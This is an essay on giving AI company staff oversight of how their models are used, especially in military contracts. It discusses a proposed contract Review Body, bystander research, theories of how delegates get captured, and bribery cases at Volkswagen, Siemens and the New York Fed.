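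The *AI 2040 transparency plan* would let everyone, not only employees, follow almost all of a company's research. But it would also let most commercial customers use models slightly behind the frontier without the company keeping any record of what they did, so staff would have no records of that use to inspect. The plan would therefore expose a secret training run much more reliably than a customer's misuse of an ordinary chatbot.

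### Shared responsibility and unread records

When all employees can read a contract, each may leave it to the others to act. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. John Darley and Bibb Latané demonstrated it in an experiment with New York University students, reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Each student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom with other voices, which were recordings. One was of a young man who mentioned that he was prone to seizures and later began to stammer, choke and ask for help. The students could not hear how any other listener reacted.

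Of the 13 students who thought only they could hear the man having a seizure, 85% went for help before it ended. So did 62% of the 26 who thought one other person was listening, and 31% of the 13 who thought four others were. Average response times rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then 166.

Each person was much less likely to act in a larger group, but this is weaker evidence against universal access than it seems, because the victim needs only one person to act. If each of *n* listeners independently goes for help with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With the rates from the experiment, that gives 85% for one listener, 86% for two and 84% for five, so the victim's chances were almost the same in all three cases.

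Groups can be less likely to report a problem when their members can watch one another. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Latané and Darley had male students fill in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room through a vent. Of 24 students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke within six minutes. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only three of eight groups. If group members had acted as independently as the students who were alone, someone would have reported it in about 98% of groups. They seem to have taken one another's calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. Employees could make the same mistake if a contract's page showed that 900 colleagues had opened it and none had objected. A company could reduce this risk by hiding the count and letting people raise concerns privately.

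Real crowds have helped more often than these experiments might suggest. Richard Philpot and colleagues, in *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), studied security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and help was more likely when more people were present. Employees also have longer than a few minutes to react to a contract, and can discuss it with one another.

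However, people notice a street fight without looking for it, while staff would have to choose to open a contract. Open-source software shows what can happen when nobody looks. Anyone could read the code of OpenSSL, which protected much of the web's traffic, but a serious flaw called Heartbleed remained in its released versions for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014. Many of the companies that relied on the code presumably thought someone else was checking it.

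A company that opens its contracts to all staff also needs to assign people to read them. It could send each new contract to the teams whose work it uses and ask a named person in each team to read it. The engineers who improve how Gemini reads images, for example, would receive the contracts that involve images. Everyone else could still look at them. Two organisers of the 2018 protest at Google warned against leaving this to volunteers, as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google employees are organizing to protest the company's secret, censored search engine*: "Individual employees organizing against the latest dubious project cannot be our only safeguard."

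### Readers without training

Few employees have the training to judge the records alone, but open access lets them ask each other for help. An engineer who doesn't understand a clause can send it to a colleague in the legal department, who can open the same page. Committee members would have to check what they may reveal before asking such a wide range of people.

AI can also help staff read the records. Under the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, members of the public could ask an AI system to search the research records and write a short report, and a company could offer its staff the same service. But leaders who can change a model's instructions for a customer can also change them for the model that summarises the records. Staff would need to see the documents behind each summary, and some of them would have to check the summaries against those documents.

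Summaries designed to protect privacy could also hide a strange use by a single customer, which is what staff would be looking for. For example, Anthropic's Clio, a tool described in 2024, groups users' conversations by topic and leaves out groups with too few users to make individuals harder to identify.

Untrained readers will also raise false alarms. Someone might mistake an army hospital's contract for a weapons project, or a routine test for a secret one. Answering these complaints takes time, and after enough of them people may ignore a real one. Attaching a plain-language explanation to each contract would prevent some mistakes. Employees also misunderstand contracts they can't read, because they have only rumours and press reports to go on.

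### The incentive to stop keeping records

Leaders who expect the whole staff to read a document may decide not to write it. Google has already avoided keeping records for fear that regulators and opponents in court would read them. In the US government's antitrust case over its search business, Judge Amit Mehta described in 2024 "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail". Google set many internal chats to delete after 24 hours by default and encouraged employees to copy lawyers into sensitive emails. It might take similar precautions against its own staff.

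Openness doesn't always discourage people from keeping records. *The Impact of the Freedom of Information Act on Central Government in the UK* (2010), by Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover, found little evidence that officials had stopped writing down advice because the public might read it. Large organisations need records to do their work, and people who leave no record of their decisions may struggle to defend them later.

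Much of the information about how models are used would be particularly hard to avoid creating. Customers want signed contracts. The company has to measure usage if it charges by usage, and it has to allocate computing power to run the model. A system prompt is written text, so any change to it is made in writing. Leaders could still leave out their reasons, describe a military project as "cloud services" or exempt a favoured team from logging.

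Technical controls can make some of these omissions harder. Forethought suggests allowing access to models that lack the usual safeguards only through systems that record their use, or only with several people's permission. It wants these controls to work even against the most senior executives. A company could apply the same rule to customer accounts by keeping each account inactive until someone has entered its contract, purpose and instructions in the shared register.

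Candid investigations are harder to protect, because a company can choose not to start one. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* acknowledges a similar problem with publishing all safety research. Companies might avoid tests that could make them look bad, because they couldn't hide the results. An AI company might likewise stop asking awkward questions about its customers if it had to show every inquiry to all staff. Its investigators would probably write more frankly for a few delegates than for several thousand colleagues.

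## The case for a committee that sees everything and reports to everyone

In a mixed design, investigators can write frankly for a few delegates while everyone else gets a shorter report. Alex Turner worked out a detailed version while he was a researcher at DeepMind and hoped Google would offer it to the Pentagon. He later published it as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (2026) for any company to use.

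The Framework sets two standards for AI sold to military, intelligence, police and immigration agencies. Standard 1 requires "appropriate human control" over any system that selects and attacks targets, so an accountable person must make an independent judgement about each attack. Standard 2 forbids using AI to turn bulk data into profiles or risk scores of people unless someone already had a specific reason to investigate them. A seven-member Review Body judges contracts against these standards and reports every year to the company's AI staff.

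Members of the Body could read the full terms and deployment plans of the government AI contracts it covers, and ask the salespeople for briefings. Some details might be classified, but nobody could use classification to hide a contract's existence, agency or stated purpose from the Body. The Body would not see all model-use information, because its remit leaves out private customers, the company's own use of its models, and ordinary cloud storage and computing.

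### Who sits on the Review Body

The company's chief scientist consults other executives, then appoints the members for staggered two-year terms. At least four must come from AI research or development, two from teams that handle defence or public-sector work, and one from outside AI research and engineering, such as a lawyer who specialises in armed conflict. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner says he gave Google's cloud division two seats to make the plan easier for a likely opponent to accept. Those two members would also know how defence contracts work, while the other five would have no career stake in defence revenue.

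The two commercial members must step aside when a contract comes from their own team or reporting chain, but they can vote on all others. At least four members must take part in every review.

Two or three members hold top-secret clearances. The rest stay uncleared because Turner wanted a majority who were not bound to secrecy by classification rules. The cleared members read the secret details and write an unclassified summary for their colleagues, who can send in a second cleared reviewer if they doubt the summary.

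Members spend at least a fifth of their working time on the Body, and at least four full-time staff prepare the papers, run audits and draft the yearly report. Together that equals more than five full-time people.

### Review before and after signing

The Body must review any contract that might break either standard before the company signs it. An AI researcher on the Body decides which contracts qualify. The Body has ten business days after confirming it has all the documents, and it can take up to ten more by issuing a written hold. If the time runs out without a hold or an adverse finding, the company may sign. Turner kept the deadlines short so that the cloud division could not complain of long delays.

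Contracts for work such as translation, logistics or maintenance can go ahead immediately. The Body can check them within 15 business days of signing, and it audits a sample every year. If a check shows that a contract raises one of the standards, the contract moves to a full review. Any two members can also reopen any active contract when they learn something new, whether from a newspaper or a colleague in customer support.

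The Body can find a contract compliant, non-compliant or in need of changes, but it cannot block one. Only the chief scientist or the chief executive can override an adverse finding. Turner deliberately left the decision with them and relied on the report to staff to make overrides uncomfortable. He says the aim is to add friction to unethical deals, and accepts that the Body would not prevent them.

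The Framework does give the Body power to block or delay some company decisions. The company needs its approval before removing or weakening the systems that monitor how agencies use the models, because every other check depends on them. If the Body has fewer than four members, contracts that need review before signing must wait until the chief scientist fills the empty seats, so leaders cannot speed up a deal by letting seats stay empty.

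### An invented contract

Suppose a border agency has bought the phone location records of two million people from a data broker. It wants to use an AI company's model to score how likely each person is to be a smuggler. On Monday 1 March 2027 the sales team sends the contract to the Review Body, which confirms the same day that the documents are complete. An AI researcher on the Body judges that the plan may break Standard 2, so the company cannot sign yet. One of the commercial members steps aside because their team negotiated the deal.

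The Body has until 15 March. By then the agency still hasn't explained what will happen to people with high scores, so the members issue a written hold, which extends the deadline to 29 March. On 24 March they vote 5–1 that the contract is non-compliant, because the model would profile people nobody had a specific reason to suspect. Their written finding lists the documents they read and the criteria they used.

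They must tell the chief scientist within two business days. The chief scientist then has two more business days to override the finding or refer it to the chief executive, and refers it. On 6 April the chief executive decides to go ahead, writing that a border officer will look at every score and that a competitor would otherwise take the work. When a contract is already in force, leaders have 30 days to explain such a decision in writing, but here they must do so before signing. The company signs that afternoon.

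The members read the explanation and vote 5–1 to maintain their finding. They write a reply and file it with the finding and the explanation. In January 2028 the Body publishes its yearly report and includes this override in the total.

If six of the seven members had maintained the finding, they would have sent the papers to a committee of the company's board of directors, which could have asked for a briefing but had no obligation to act. For a breach of Standard 1, five votes would have been enough. These thresholds work badly with the rule on stepping aside. In this case the remaining commercial member could block the referral by voting no. If both commercial members had stepped aside, a profiling case could never have reached the board, if "6 of 7 members" is read literally. Turner included the referral partly as something he could give up in negotiations.

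### What employees would find out

AI staff would learn from the January report that leaders had gone ahead once despite an adverse finding, that the chief executive had made the decision, and that the Body still disagreed. They would also see how many contracts the Body had reviewed, by type of agency and level of classification, and how often someone had restricted its access. They would not learn that the override concerned a border agency or phone records.

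An employee working on the border project could learn more, and sooner. Any AI employee assigned to a deployment that the Framework covers can ask for its compliance status and must get an answer within ten business days. Someone who asked on the day of the signing would hear by 20 April that leaders had overridden a finding of non-compliance. They could then refuse to keep working on the project without losing their job, and a request to move could not count against them in a performance review. Their managers would not see the answer unless the employee chose to share it.

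| | Yearly report to AI staff | Answer to an employee on the project |
|---|---|---|
| Whether leaders overrode a finding | Yes, as a total for the year | Yes |
| Whether the chief scientist or the chief executive decided | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the Body still disagreed | Yes | No |
| Which standard the contract broke | Not required | Yes |
| The customer's name and the contract terms | No | No |
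| The Body's reasons and the leaders' explanation | No | No |

Many of the people who build the models could not use this right. An engineer who improves how Gemini reads images contributes to every product that uses the model, but might not be assigned to any particular military deployment. The right would also have done little for Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who resigned in October. She told Biddle that she could no longer work at a company that was going to help kill people. She objected to the whole company's conduct, not only to her own project.

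The yearly totals would also give staff little idea of how serious a dispute was. Overriding a finding would add one to the total whether it concerned the movements of two million people or a small police department's trial. The Body counts each agency separately, so one contract shared by ten police departments could add ten.

A high count of "compliant" contracts would also be hard to interpret. Lawfare notes that the Pentagon's recent AI deals reportedly use a type of agreement that falls outside the main federal contracting rules, so the safeguards are whatever the two sides negotiate. Without knowing the type of agreement, an outsider can't tell whether a company could enforce its red lines. Employees who saw only the totals would have the same problem and would have to trust that the Body had checked.

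Totals could still show staff that a review had worked. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. Its official reason was a lack of "resourcing", but records seen by Bloomberg, which *Why I left Google DeepMind* quotes, show that it withdrew after an internal ethics review. Employees who heard only the official reason would not have known that the review had stopped anything. Under the Framework, the totals would at least have shown them one more adverse finding that leaders had acted on.

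### Legal privilege and late news

Staff don't see the Body's reasons because Turner wanted its papers to be legally privileged. A non-voting lawyer from the general counsel's office attends every discussion so that the papers count as communications made to obtain legal advice. Turner presents this as a benefit to the company. In 2026 a US appeals court upheld a $42 million verdict against CACI, a defence contractor, over torture at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. An AI company facing a similar lawsuit could use the Body's records to show that it had taken care, but the people suing it could not demand them.

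Only the general counsel could waive this privilege, so the company could release the findings that made it look careful and withhold the one about the border agency. In practice, the company might have less control than Turner expects. US courts look at whether a document was written to get legal advice, and a lawyer's presence isn't enough to prove that. If a company deliberately discloses part of a privileged record, a court can also order it to disclose related parts that in fairness should be read with it.

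The yearly report may come too late to be useful. In the hypothetical case, most staff at the AI company would hear about the override nine months after the signing, when the agency might already have scored all two million people. Employees learned of Google's real Pentagon deal from the press almost immediately. A yearly report would therefore be most useful for contracts that journalists had missed, but nobody else would be pressing the company to reconsider those contracts before the report came out.

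Staff would hear much sooner about threats to the Body itself. If leaders want to dissolve it, cut its budget or restrict its access, they must give all AI staff 30 days' written notice and a reason. Leaving a seat empty for 30 days or reorganising so that AI work moves out of the Body's reach counts as such a change. The Body keeps its powers during the notice period. If a majority of members conclude that someone has seriously impaired their work, and the problem remains 15 days after they tell the chief scientist, they must inform staff within the next 24 hours. A member who resigns over the handling of a finding can tell staff the general nature of the disagreement without asking permission.

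Turner wrote these rules because Google's leaders had weakened the company's 2018 principles, which staff pressure had helped create. He argues that an advisory body is useless if leaders can quietly defund it or replace its members. The notice must also disclose any unresolved adverse findings, so a chief executive who tried to abolish the Body after the border contract might have to tell staff more about that contract than they would learn from the yearly report. This should discourage leaders from abolishing the Body during a dispute. However, the 30-day rule is only company policy, and the Framework names no outside authority that could enforce it.

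In this design, the chief scientist appoints the members, can remove one by giving the others a written explanation, and can override the findings. Turner wanted the design to depend on trusting as few people as possible. He chose the chief scientist because at Google that was Jeff Dean, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support autonomous weapons. Turner thinks the chief scientist only has to be reasonable long enough to appoint a good Body. But terms expire, so someone has to keep making good appointments, and an executive's appointees may find it hard to stay independent.

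### What happened to the proposal at Google

Turner took the plan to Dean first. Over lunch on 17 March 2026 he suggested that Dean lead the Review Body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner wrote to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They didn't reply until he reminded them, and then one of them sent him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months.

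Turner told the senior staff that this might be too late, because the Pentagon had given its AI contractors until 8 July to accept "any lawful use" terms. He offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions, but says they never replied. This is Turner's own account, and he notes that readers can't verify his descriptions of private conversations.

Google signed its deal in late April, despite its senior managers' assurances, and Turner left on 9 June. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner concludes that society cannot rely on ethical people to stand firm and needs "review bodies that cannot be quietly dissolved". Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that by August multiple employees had said publicly that they had resigned over the deal.

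As far as Turner could tell, nobody with authority ever evaluated the plan, so its fate is weak evidence about whether it would work. Hassabis gave a general reason to doubt it when he told his biographer that even a governance board would probably fail to do the right thing under real pressure. Turner replies that an executive like Hassabis, who takes part in the decisions, faces the same pressure, has company shares and friendships at stake, and doesn't have to report anything to staff. This is a good reason to want a report, but it doesn't show that board members would be braver than Hassabis expects.

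Turner acknowledges that the Pentagon would also have rejected the plan. The Framework would have required the Pentagon to show the company the legal reasoning behind its intended uses. On networks with no connection to the company, the Framework would have allowed only narrow models for tasks such as translation, with targeting and profiling abilities removed. Turner answers that Google could have walked away. But if its leaders had wanted the deal anyway, they could have overridden the Body and signed. In that case, the plan would have changed what staff knew about the contract but not its terms.

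Google's leadership changed soon afterwards in a way that would have tested the plan. Dean left in August to start a company, and Hassabis became chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent, according to Peers's *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*. Under the Framework, Dean's powers over the Body would have passed to its chair, a member he had chosen. But the Framework doesn't specify whether the next chief scientist would then take them over from the chair. If that were the rule, they might have gone to Hassabis, who co-wrote the 2025 announcement that dropped Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance. A company that adopts the design should settle this in advance, perhaps by letting the remaining members approve any new appointment.

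### Other ways to report to staff

Quarterly reports would be a simple improvement. Elected works councils in Germany have to report to a staff meeting every quarter, under section 43 of the Works Constitution Act. In the invented case, a report at the end of June would have told staff about the override within three months of the signing. But more frequent reports cover fewer cases, which makes it easier to work out which contract each case involves. If the company announced only one new border contract between April and June, and that quarter's report showed one override involving an immigration agency, staff would probably guess which contract it was.

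A company could also notify staff of each override separately. Leaders already owe the Body a written explanation, so they could send staff a short notice on the same day. There would probably be few of these notices, so people would be more likely to read them than a long report. Telling staff before signing a deal would be even better, because they could object while the company could still change its mind. Leaders would resist this most, since it would let staff campaign against a deal during the final negotiations.

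Staff would know what the disputes were about if the Body published summaries by type of use. It already has to sort contracts into categories such as surveillance, predictive policing and the identification of people from their faces or fingerprints, so it could easily report its findings under the same headings. It could also describe each override in a sentence, such as "A law enforcement agency will use our model to score people from purchased location data." That would be enough for most employees to decide whether they objected, and it wouldn't name the customer. The cleared members already write unclassified summaries of secret contracts for their colleagues on the Body, and could write a shorter version for staff. The company would have to keep these summaries separate from its legal advice, because sharing privileged papers with thousands of employees could end the privilege.

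OpenAI went further in March 2026 by publishing additional terms from its own Pentagon contract. Readers can check the wording for themselves, but it may not answer their questions. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* asks what the contract means by "mass domestic surveillance" and which forms of it OpenAI believes the law allows. Delegates who had read the whole contract and questioned the negotiators could answer both questions in a note beside the published clauses.

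A company could extend the right to ask questions to any employee who helped build a model, letting them ask whether it is running in a deployment that leaders approved over the Body's objection. The engineer working on how Gemini reads images would get an answer. At DeepMind, the company might have to tell hundreds of people "yes" after a single override. If all of them could refuse to work on the model, the company would be conceding far more than under Turner's rule, which covers only the staff of one project. It might agree to answer the question but not to let everyone who asked stop work. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind's union organisers want a collective agreement that includes a right to refuse certain projects, so they would probably press for both rights.

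Employees could also ask the delegates about the yearly report, such as why the number of restricted contracts had doubled or whether an override involved children's data. The delegates would have to be careful, because a series of narrow questions can reveal a secret even when each answer seems harmless. Someone could ask whether the customer was a border agency, then whether the data came from phones, and then whether the company signed in April. The delegates could reduce this risk by collecting questions and answering them together every quarter, in writing and for all staff. They should also publish the questions they decline to answer, so that employees can see which subjects the delegates avoid.

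## Whether company leaders could capture the delegates

A report to staff is useful only if the delegates are willing to write down what they find. Company leaders could undermine this from the start by choosing delegates who are unlikely to object. For example, a chief executive could appoint a respected engineer who believes that governments alone should decide how armies use AI. The engineer would act in good faith but find few problems to report. Under Turner's Framework, the chief scientist appoints all seven members, so one person's preferences would shape the whole group.

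Once delegates are in office, leaders can reward or threaten them. A delegate on the payroll still has a manager, a bonus, and perhaps shares that the company has promised but not yet handed over. Without stating their reasons, leaders can promote a delegate for staying silent or threaten one with a poor review for neglecting ordinary work.

Leaders can also control what honest delegates see or may repeat. Anthropic has some control over what METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, may repeat. In October 2026 it gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, as Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can make them remove certain kinds of information, including customer data. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI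 R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions affected them, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. Delegates who report on model uses would need at least that right, because an exception for customer data could cover most of what staff want to know.

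Finally, delegates may slowly adopt management's outlook. They sit in meetings with the sales team, learn how hard a negotiation was, and begin to feel that an adverse finding would be unfair to people they like. This can happen without anyone planning it, and the delegates would sincerely deny that it had.

### When a bribe pays

Economists have a standard model of collusion between a supervisor and the person they supervise, which comes from *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper that appeared in a journal in 1986. In the model, a principal who wants a job done but cannot check the work hires a supervisor to watch the agent who does it. In the restatement in *A note on hierarchies and bureaucracies* (Wu, 2010), the principal can be anyone "affected by the agent's activity", not just an owner. At an AI company, the staff could be the principal, the delegates the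 supervisor, and the leaders the agent.

In the model, the agent knows whether the job is easy or hard. The supervisor sometimes gets proof of which it is and sometimes learns nothing. The supervisor can hide this proof but cannot forge it. An agent with an easy job would like the supervisor to hide it, because the agent could then do less work for the same pay.

Let *G* be what the agent gains from the supervisor's silence, and *R* the reward the supervisor gives up by staying silent. The supervisor will accept only a bribe larger than *R*, and the agent will offer only a bribe smaller than *G*, so a bribe is possible exactly when *G* > *R*. The principal can prevent it by paying the supervisor at least *G* for proof, or by changing the agent's contract so that the agent gains less from silence.

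Suppose a dubious government contract would earn an executive a bonus of $500,000. A delegate who reported it would gain only a clear conscience and some thanks from colleagues, which they value at $50,000. Any payment for silence between $50,000 and $500,000 would leave both better off. The risk of exposure narrows that range. If the delegate sees a one-in-ten chance of a scandal that would cost them $1 million, they will want another $100,000, for a total of at least $150,000, which is still well below the executive's bonus.

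Staff are in a weaker position than Tirole's principal because company leaders set the delegates' pay. Staff can't outbid the executive, and leaders can disguise a bribe as an ordinary promotion. Paying delegates for each misuse they find, the remedy in Tirole's model, would also be unsafe. The supervisor in the model can't invent evidence, but whether a contract breaks an ethical standard is partly a matter of judgement, so a bounty would tempt delegates to report too many breaches.

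Tirole's model also shows why a report with no adverse findings is hard to interpret. The supervisor sometimes learns nothing for innocent reasons, so the principal can't treat silence as proof of a bribe. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add the possibility that the agent pays the supervisor to stop looking. A leader could do this by offering a delegate work so interesting that they have no time to read contracts, and the delegate would never have to lie. Bac and Kucuksenel find that the principal can ignore this danger if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply, which is another reason to give delegates searchable records of their own.

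### Seven delegates and one appointer

Having several delegates helps only if leaders have to capture them separately. Suppose each of seven delegates has a 0.3 probability, an invented figure, of being under the leaders' influence. If the captures are independent, the chance that all seven are captured is 0.3⁷, or about 0.0002. The chance that at least four are captured is about 0.13, which is the sum of C(7, *j*) × 0.3ʲ × 0.7⁷⁻ʲ for *j* from 4 to 7, where C(7, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* delegates out of seven.

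Now suppose that one executive appoints all seven delegates. There is a 0.3 probability that this executive wants a compliant group and knows how to pick one, in which case all seven are captured. Otherwise all seven are honest. Each delegate still has a 0.3 probability of capture, but the chance that at least four are captured is also 0.3, and so is the chance that all seven are.

How much this matters depends on how many votes the delegates need to act:

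| Votes needed to act | Captured delegates needed to prevent it | Chance if captures are independent | Chance if one choice decides all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.0002 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.004 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.35 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.3 |

The table supports letting any one delegate raise the alarm, because leaders would then have to capture all seven to prevent it. Turner's Framework requires six votes to send an overridden finding on profiling to the board of directors, so two captured delegates could block it. If captures are independent, the chance of at least two is 0.67. The Framework's rule that any two delegates can reopen a contract is much harder for leaders to block.

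A delegate's right to raise the alarm alone offers no protection if one executive has chosen seven delegates who will never use it. Even a small risk of capture shared by all the delegates outweighs the benefit of having many of them. Suppose there is a 0.1 probability that the executive captures all seven, and that separate pressures bring each delegate's total probability of capture to 0.3. The chance that all seven are captured is then about 0.1, more than 400 times what it would be if the captures were independent. A company would gain more from dividing the appointments among several people than from adding an eighth delegate.

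Letting one delegate raise an alarm alone would also lead to false alarms. If seven honest delegates each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless contract, the chance that at least one would object is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. A sensible compromise would let any delegate demand a full review and publish a dissent in the report to staff, but require a majority for a formal finding against a contract. One mistaken delegate could still cause some delay and embarrassment.

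### Volkswagen and Siemens

Staff elections would take the choice of delegates away from the company's leaders, but German companies have found ways to influence elected representatives. At Volkswagen, the personnel director, Peter Hartz, arranged almost €2 million in special bonuses for Klaus Volkert, who chaired the works council and represented employees at board level. According to The Irish Times' *VW worker in bribery case jailed*, the money was meant to keep Volkert and other union representatives voting with management on strategic decisions. According to Just Auto, the payments to Volkert continued for ten years, and the company also paid for some labour leaders to take foreign trips and visit prostitutes.

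The scandal began in June 2005 with claims about bribes from suppliers and dummy companies set up to win contracts abroad, then spread to the works council, according to DW's *VW Verdict*. Hartz, who faced 44 counts of breach of trust, admitted starting the payments. In January 2007 a court gave him a suspended two-year sentence and a fine. In February 2008 a court sentenced Volkert to two years and nine months in prison for inciting a breach of trust, according to The Local's *Former VW execs charged in corruption case* (2008). The judge said Volkert knew he got the money only because he sat on the works council, Just Auto reported.

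Volkert had an elected post and strong legal protection against dismissal. Neither prevented the bribery, because management used rewards instead of threats, and voters can't punish a payment they don't know about. The case concerns one powerful chairman, so it doesn't show how many works councillors take bribes. Volkswagen was also buying votes, and delegates who can't vote on contracts would have none to sell. But they could be paid to stay silent, which would be harder to notice than a strange vote.

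An obvious precaution is to publish what delegates earn and tie it to the average pay of comparable colleagues. German law already forbids companies to favour works councillors, and in January 2023 the Federal Court of Justice confirmed that managers who overpay them can be guilty of a crime. The ruling overturned the acquittals of four current or former Volkswagen managers, according to Boberg, in *Germany*. The courts were still dealing with works councillors' pay at Volkswagen more than 17 years after the first scandal broke, which suggests that it is hard to agree on the right salary for someone who has left their old job to represent colleagues. It would be just as hard for a star AI researcher who became a delegate, because their pay might have doubled had they stayed in research.

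Siemens tried to influence the works council elections themselves. In 2001 a member of its executive board, Johannes Feldmayer, signed a contract to pay €2 million a year to Wilhelm Schelsky, who led a small, business-friendly staff association called the AUB. Most of the money was officially for training courses. According to DW, prosecutors said Feldmayer wanted to strengthen the AUB to weaken IG Metall, Germany's main industrial union. The Local reported that Feldmayer denied in court that the money was meant to influence works council elections. By 2006 the payments totaled more than €30 million. DW's *Siemens Sentenced* (2008) reports that a Nuremberg court gave Feldmayer a suspended two-year sentence and Schelsky four and a half years in prison in November 2008.

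A company that backs an association like this doesn't need to bribe anyone after the vote, because it has already helped people who agree with it to win. Many of the AUB's members presumably held their views sincerely. An AI company could do something similar at little cost by giving friendly candidates paid time to campaign or a prominent place in the internal newsletter. Strict limits on campaign spending, equal space for every candidate and a rival group with a reason to investigate would all help prevent this. According to IG Metall (2009), the union and Siemens's central works council filed a criminal complaint over the illegal funding after police raided the offices of Siemens and the AUB in February 2007. The union competed with the AUB, so it was not a neutral witness, but it had a strong motive to pursue the case.

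### The bank examiners in New York

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York places examiners inside some of the largest US banks, which it supervises. In 2009, after the financial crisis, its president, William Dudley, asked Columbia University finance professor David Beim to find out why the examiners had missed so much. Beim had unlimited access and interviewed dozens of employees on the understanding that his report would stay secret. According to ProPublica, he found that examiners feared contradicting their bosses and that layers of review watered down their findings. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove the quotation, but he refused.

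The New York Fed then hired specialist examiners, among them Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in compliance. It stationed her at Goldman Sachs in late 2011. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. Her main task was to judge whether Goldman had a bank-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and she concluded that it did not. In one recording, Michael Silva, who led the Fed's team at Goldman, spends much of a 40-minute meeting urging her to change this conclusion. Segarra offers to go through the evidence with senior officials and says they may overrule her after she submits her finding. Silva fired her a week later, seven months after she started.

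The New York Fed says it dismissed Segarra for poor performance. A judge threw out her lawsuit because the facts didn't fit the law she sued under, without deciding whether her claims were true. Segarra's finding was also open to dispute, since Goldman's code of conduct had a section on conflicts of interest. But two experts told ProPublica that the section fell short of the Fed's guidance, and a Goldman executive had told Segarra that the bank had no definition of a conflict of interest.

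In the recordings, most of the pressure on Segarra comes from inside the regulator. Her manager told her to be less "conclusory" and to use the word "definitely" only when others agreed. A colleague worried that tough questions about one deal would discourage Goldman from telling examiners about the next, although the law required the bank to answer examiners' questions. Silva had called that deal "legal but shady", but he backed off after the New York Fed's general counsel warned him against claiming powers the Fed didn't have. An overseer can therefore distrust a company and still go easy on it, because colleagues and lawyers have taught them which challenges will fail.

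Dudley defended the handling of the deal at a Senate hearing in 2014. He said his staff had consulted the Spanish regulator and found the deal legal and publicly disclosed, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Regulatory Capture* (2015). Segarra's recordings cover one team at one bank, and she chose when to record. Beim's interviews are broader and support the same conclusion, though he was studying the years before she arrived.

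Delegates at an AI company would probably face stronger pressure than these examiners did. Goldman didn't pay Segarra or decide on her promotions. The examiners worked for a separate institution and had a legal right to the bank's documents, yet they still worried about keeping Goldman cooperative. But their findings passed through a long chain of managers who could soften them. Delegates who report straight to staff would avoid this, unless a chair or company lawyer edited every report.

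### Remedies and their costs

Dividing the appointments makes it much harder for one person to capture all the delegates. In the example with a single appointer, the probability of this was 0.3. Suppose instead that leaders choose two delegates, staff elect two, and a lottery picks three. Suppose also that leaders have a 0.3 probability of capturing each pair as a unit, and the same probability of capturing each lottery winner separately. If these outcomes are independent, the chance that leaders capture all seven is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3³, or about 0.002. However, the delegates will have different loyalties and may work together badly.

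A company could also divide the choice by requiring two approvals for each delegate. Senator Jack Reed complained at the 2014 hearing that the banks in effect chose the New York Fed's president, since they elected some of the directors who picked him. Dudley replied that directors from the banks had no say in the choice, and that the Federal Reserve's governors had to approve it. An AI company could let staff nominate delegates and the board of directors approve them. But either side could then block candidates, so the rules would have to provide for an empty seat, perhaps by letting the previous delegate stay on.

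Elected delegates depend on the people they inform for their seats, so they have a reason to resist management. Elections have worked badly where voters couldn't see who was paying their representatives, as at Volkswagen. Elections may also favor popular candidates over those willing to read contracts carefully. Economic committees in German companies avoid that problem only because elected works councillors choose the members.

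Fixed terms stop leaders from removing delegates as soon as they become troublesome. If the terms can't be renewed, delegates also have no reason to please anyone in the hope of reappointment. But they will still need a job afterwards. At the Senate hearing the chairman, Sherrod Brown, cited a New York Fed examiner who had left for Goldman and then received confidential information from a former colleague. A company could guarantee delegates their old jobs back and bar them for a year or two from joining the teams whose contracts they had reviewed. That would put off some good candidates, particularly people from the defence side of the business.

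The New York Fed moves its examiners to a different bank every three to five years so that they don't grow too close to the people they check. That is far too slow if capture can set in within three weeks, as the supervisor told Beim, but examiners who moved more often would lose the knowledge that makes them useful. Delegates at a single AI company can't rotate between companies, though they could swap subjects, such as military contracts and internal research. Dudley also described reviews that compare many banks at once, using examiners from different teams. Outside evaluators who work with several AI companies could make similar comparisons, but each company would worry that its secrets might reach a competitor.

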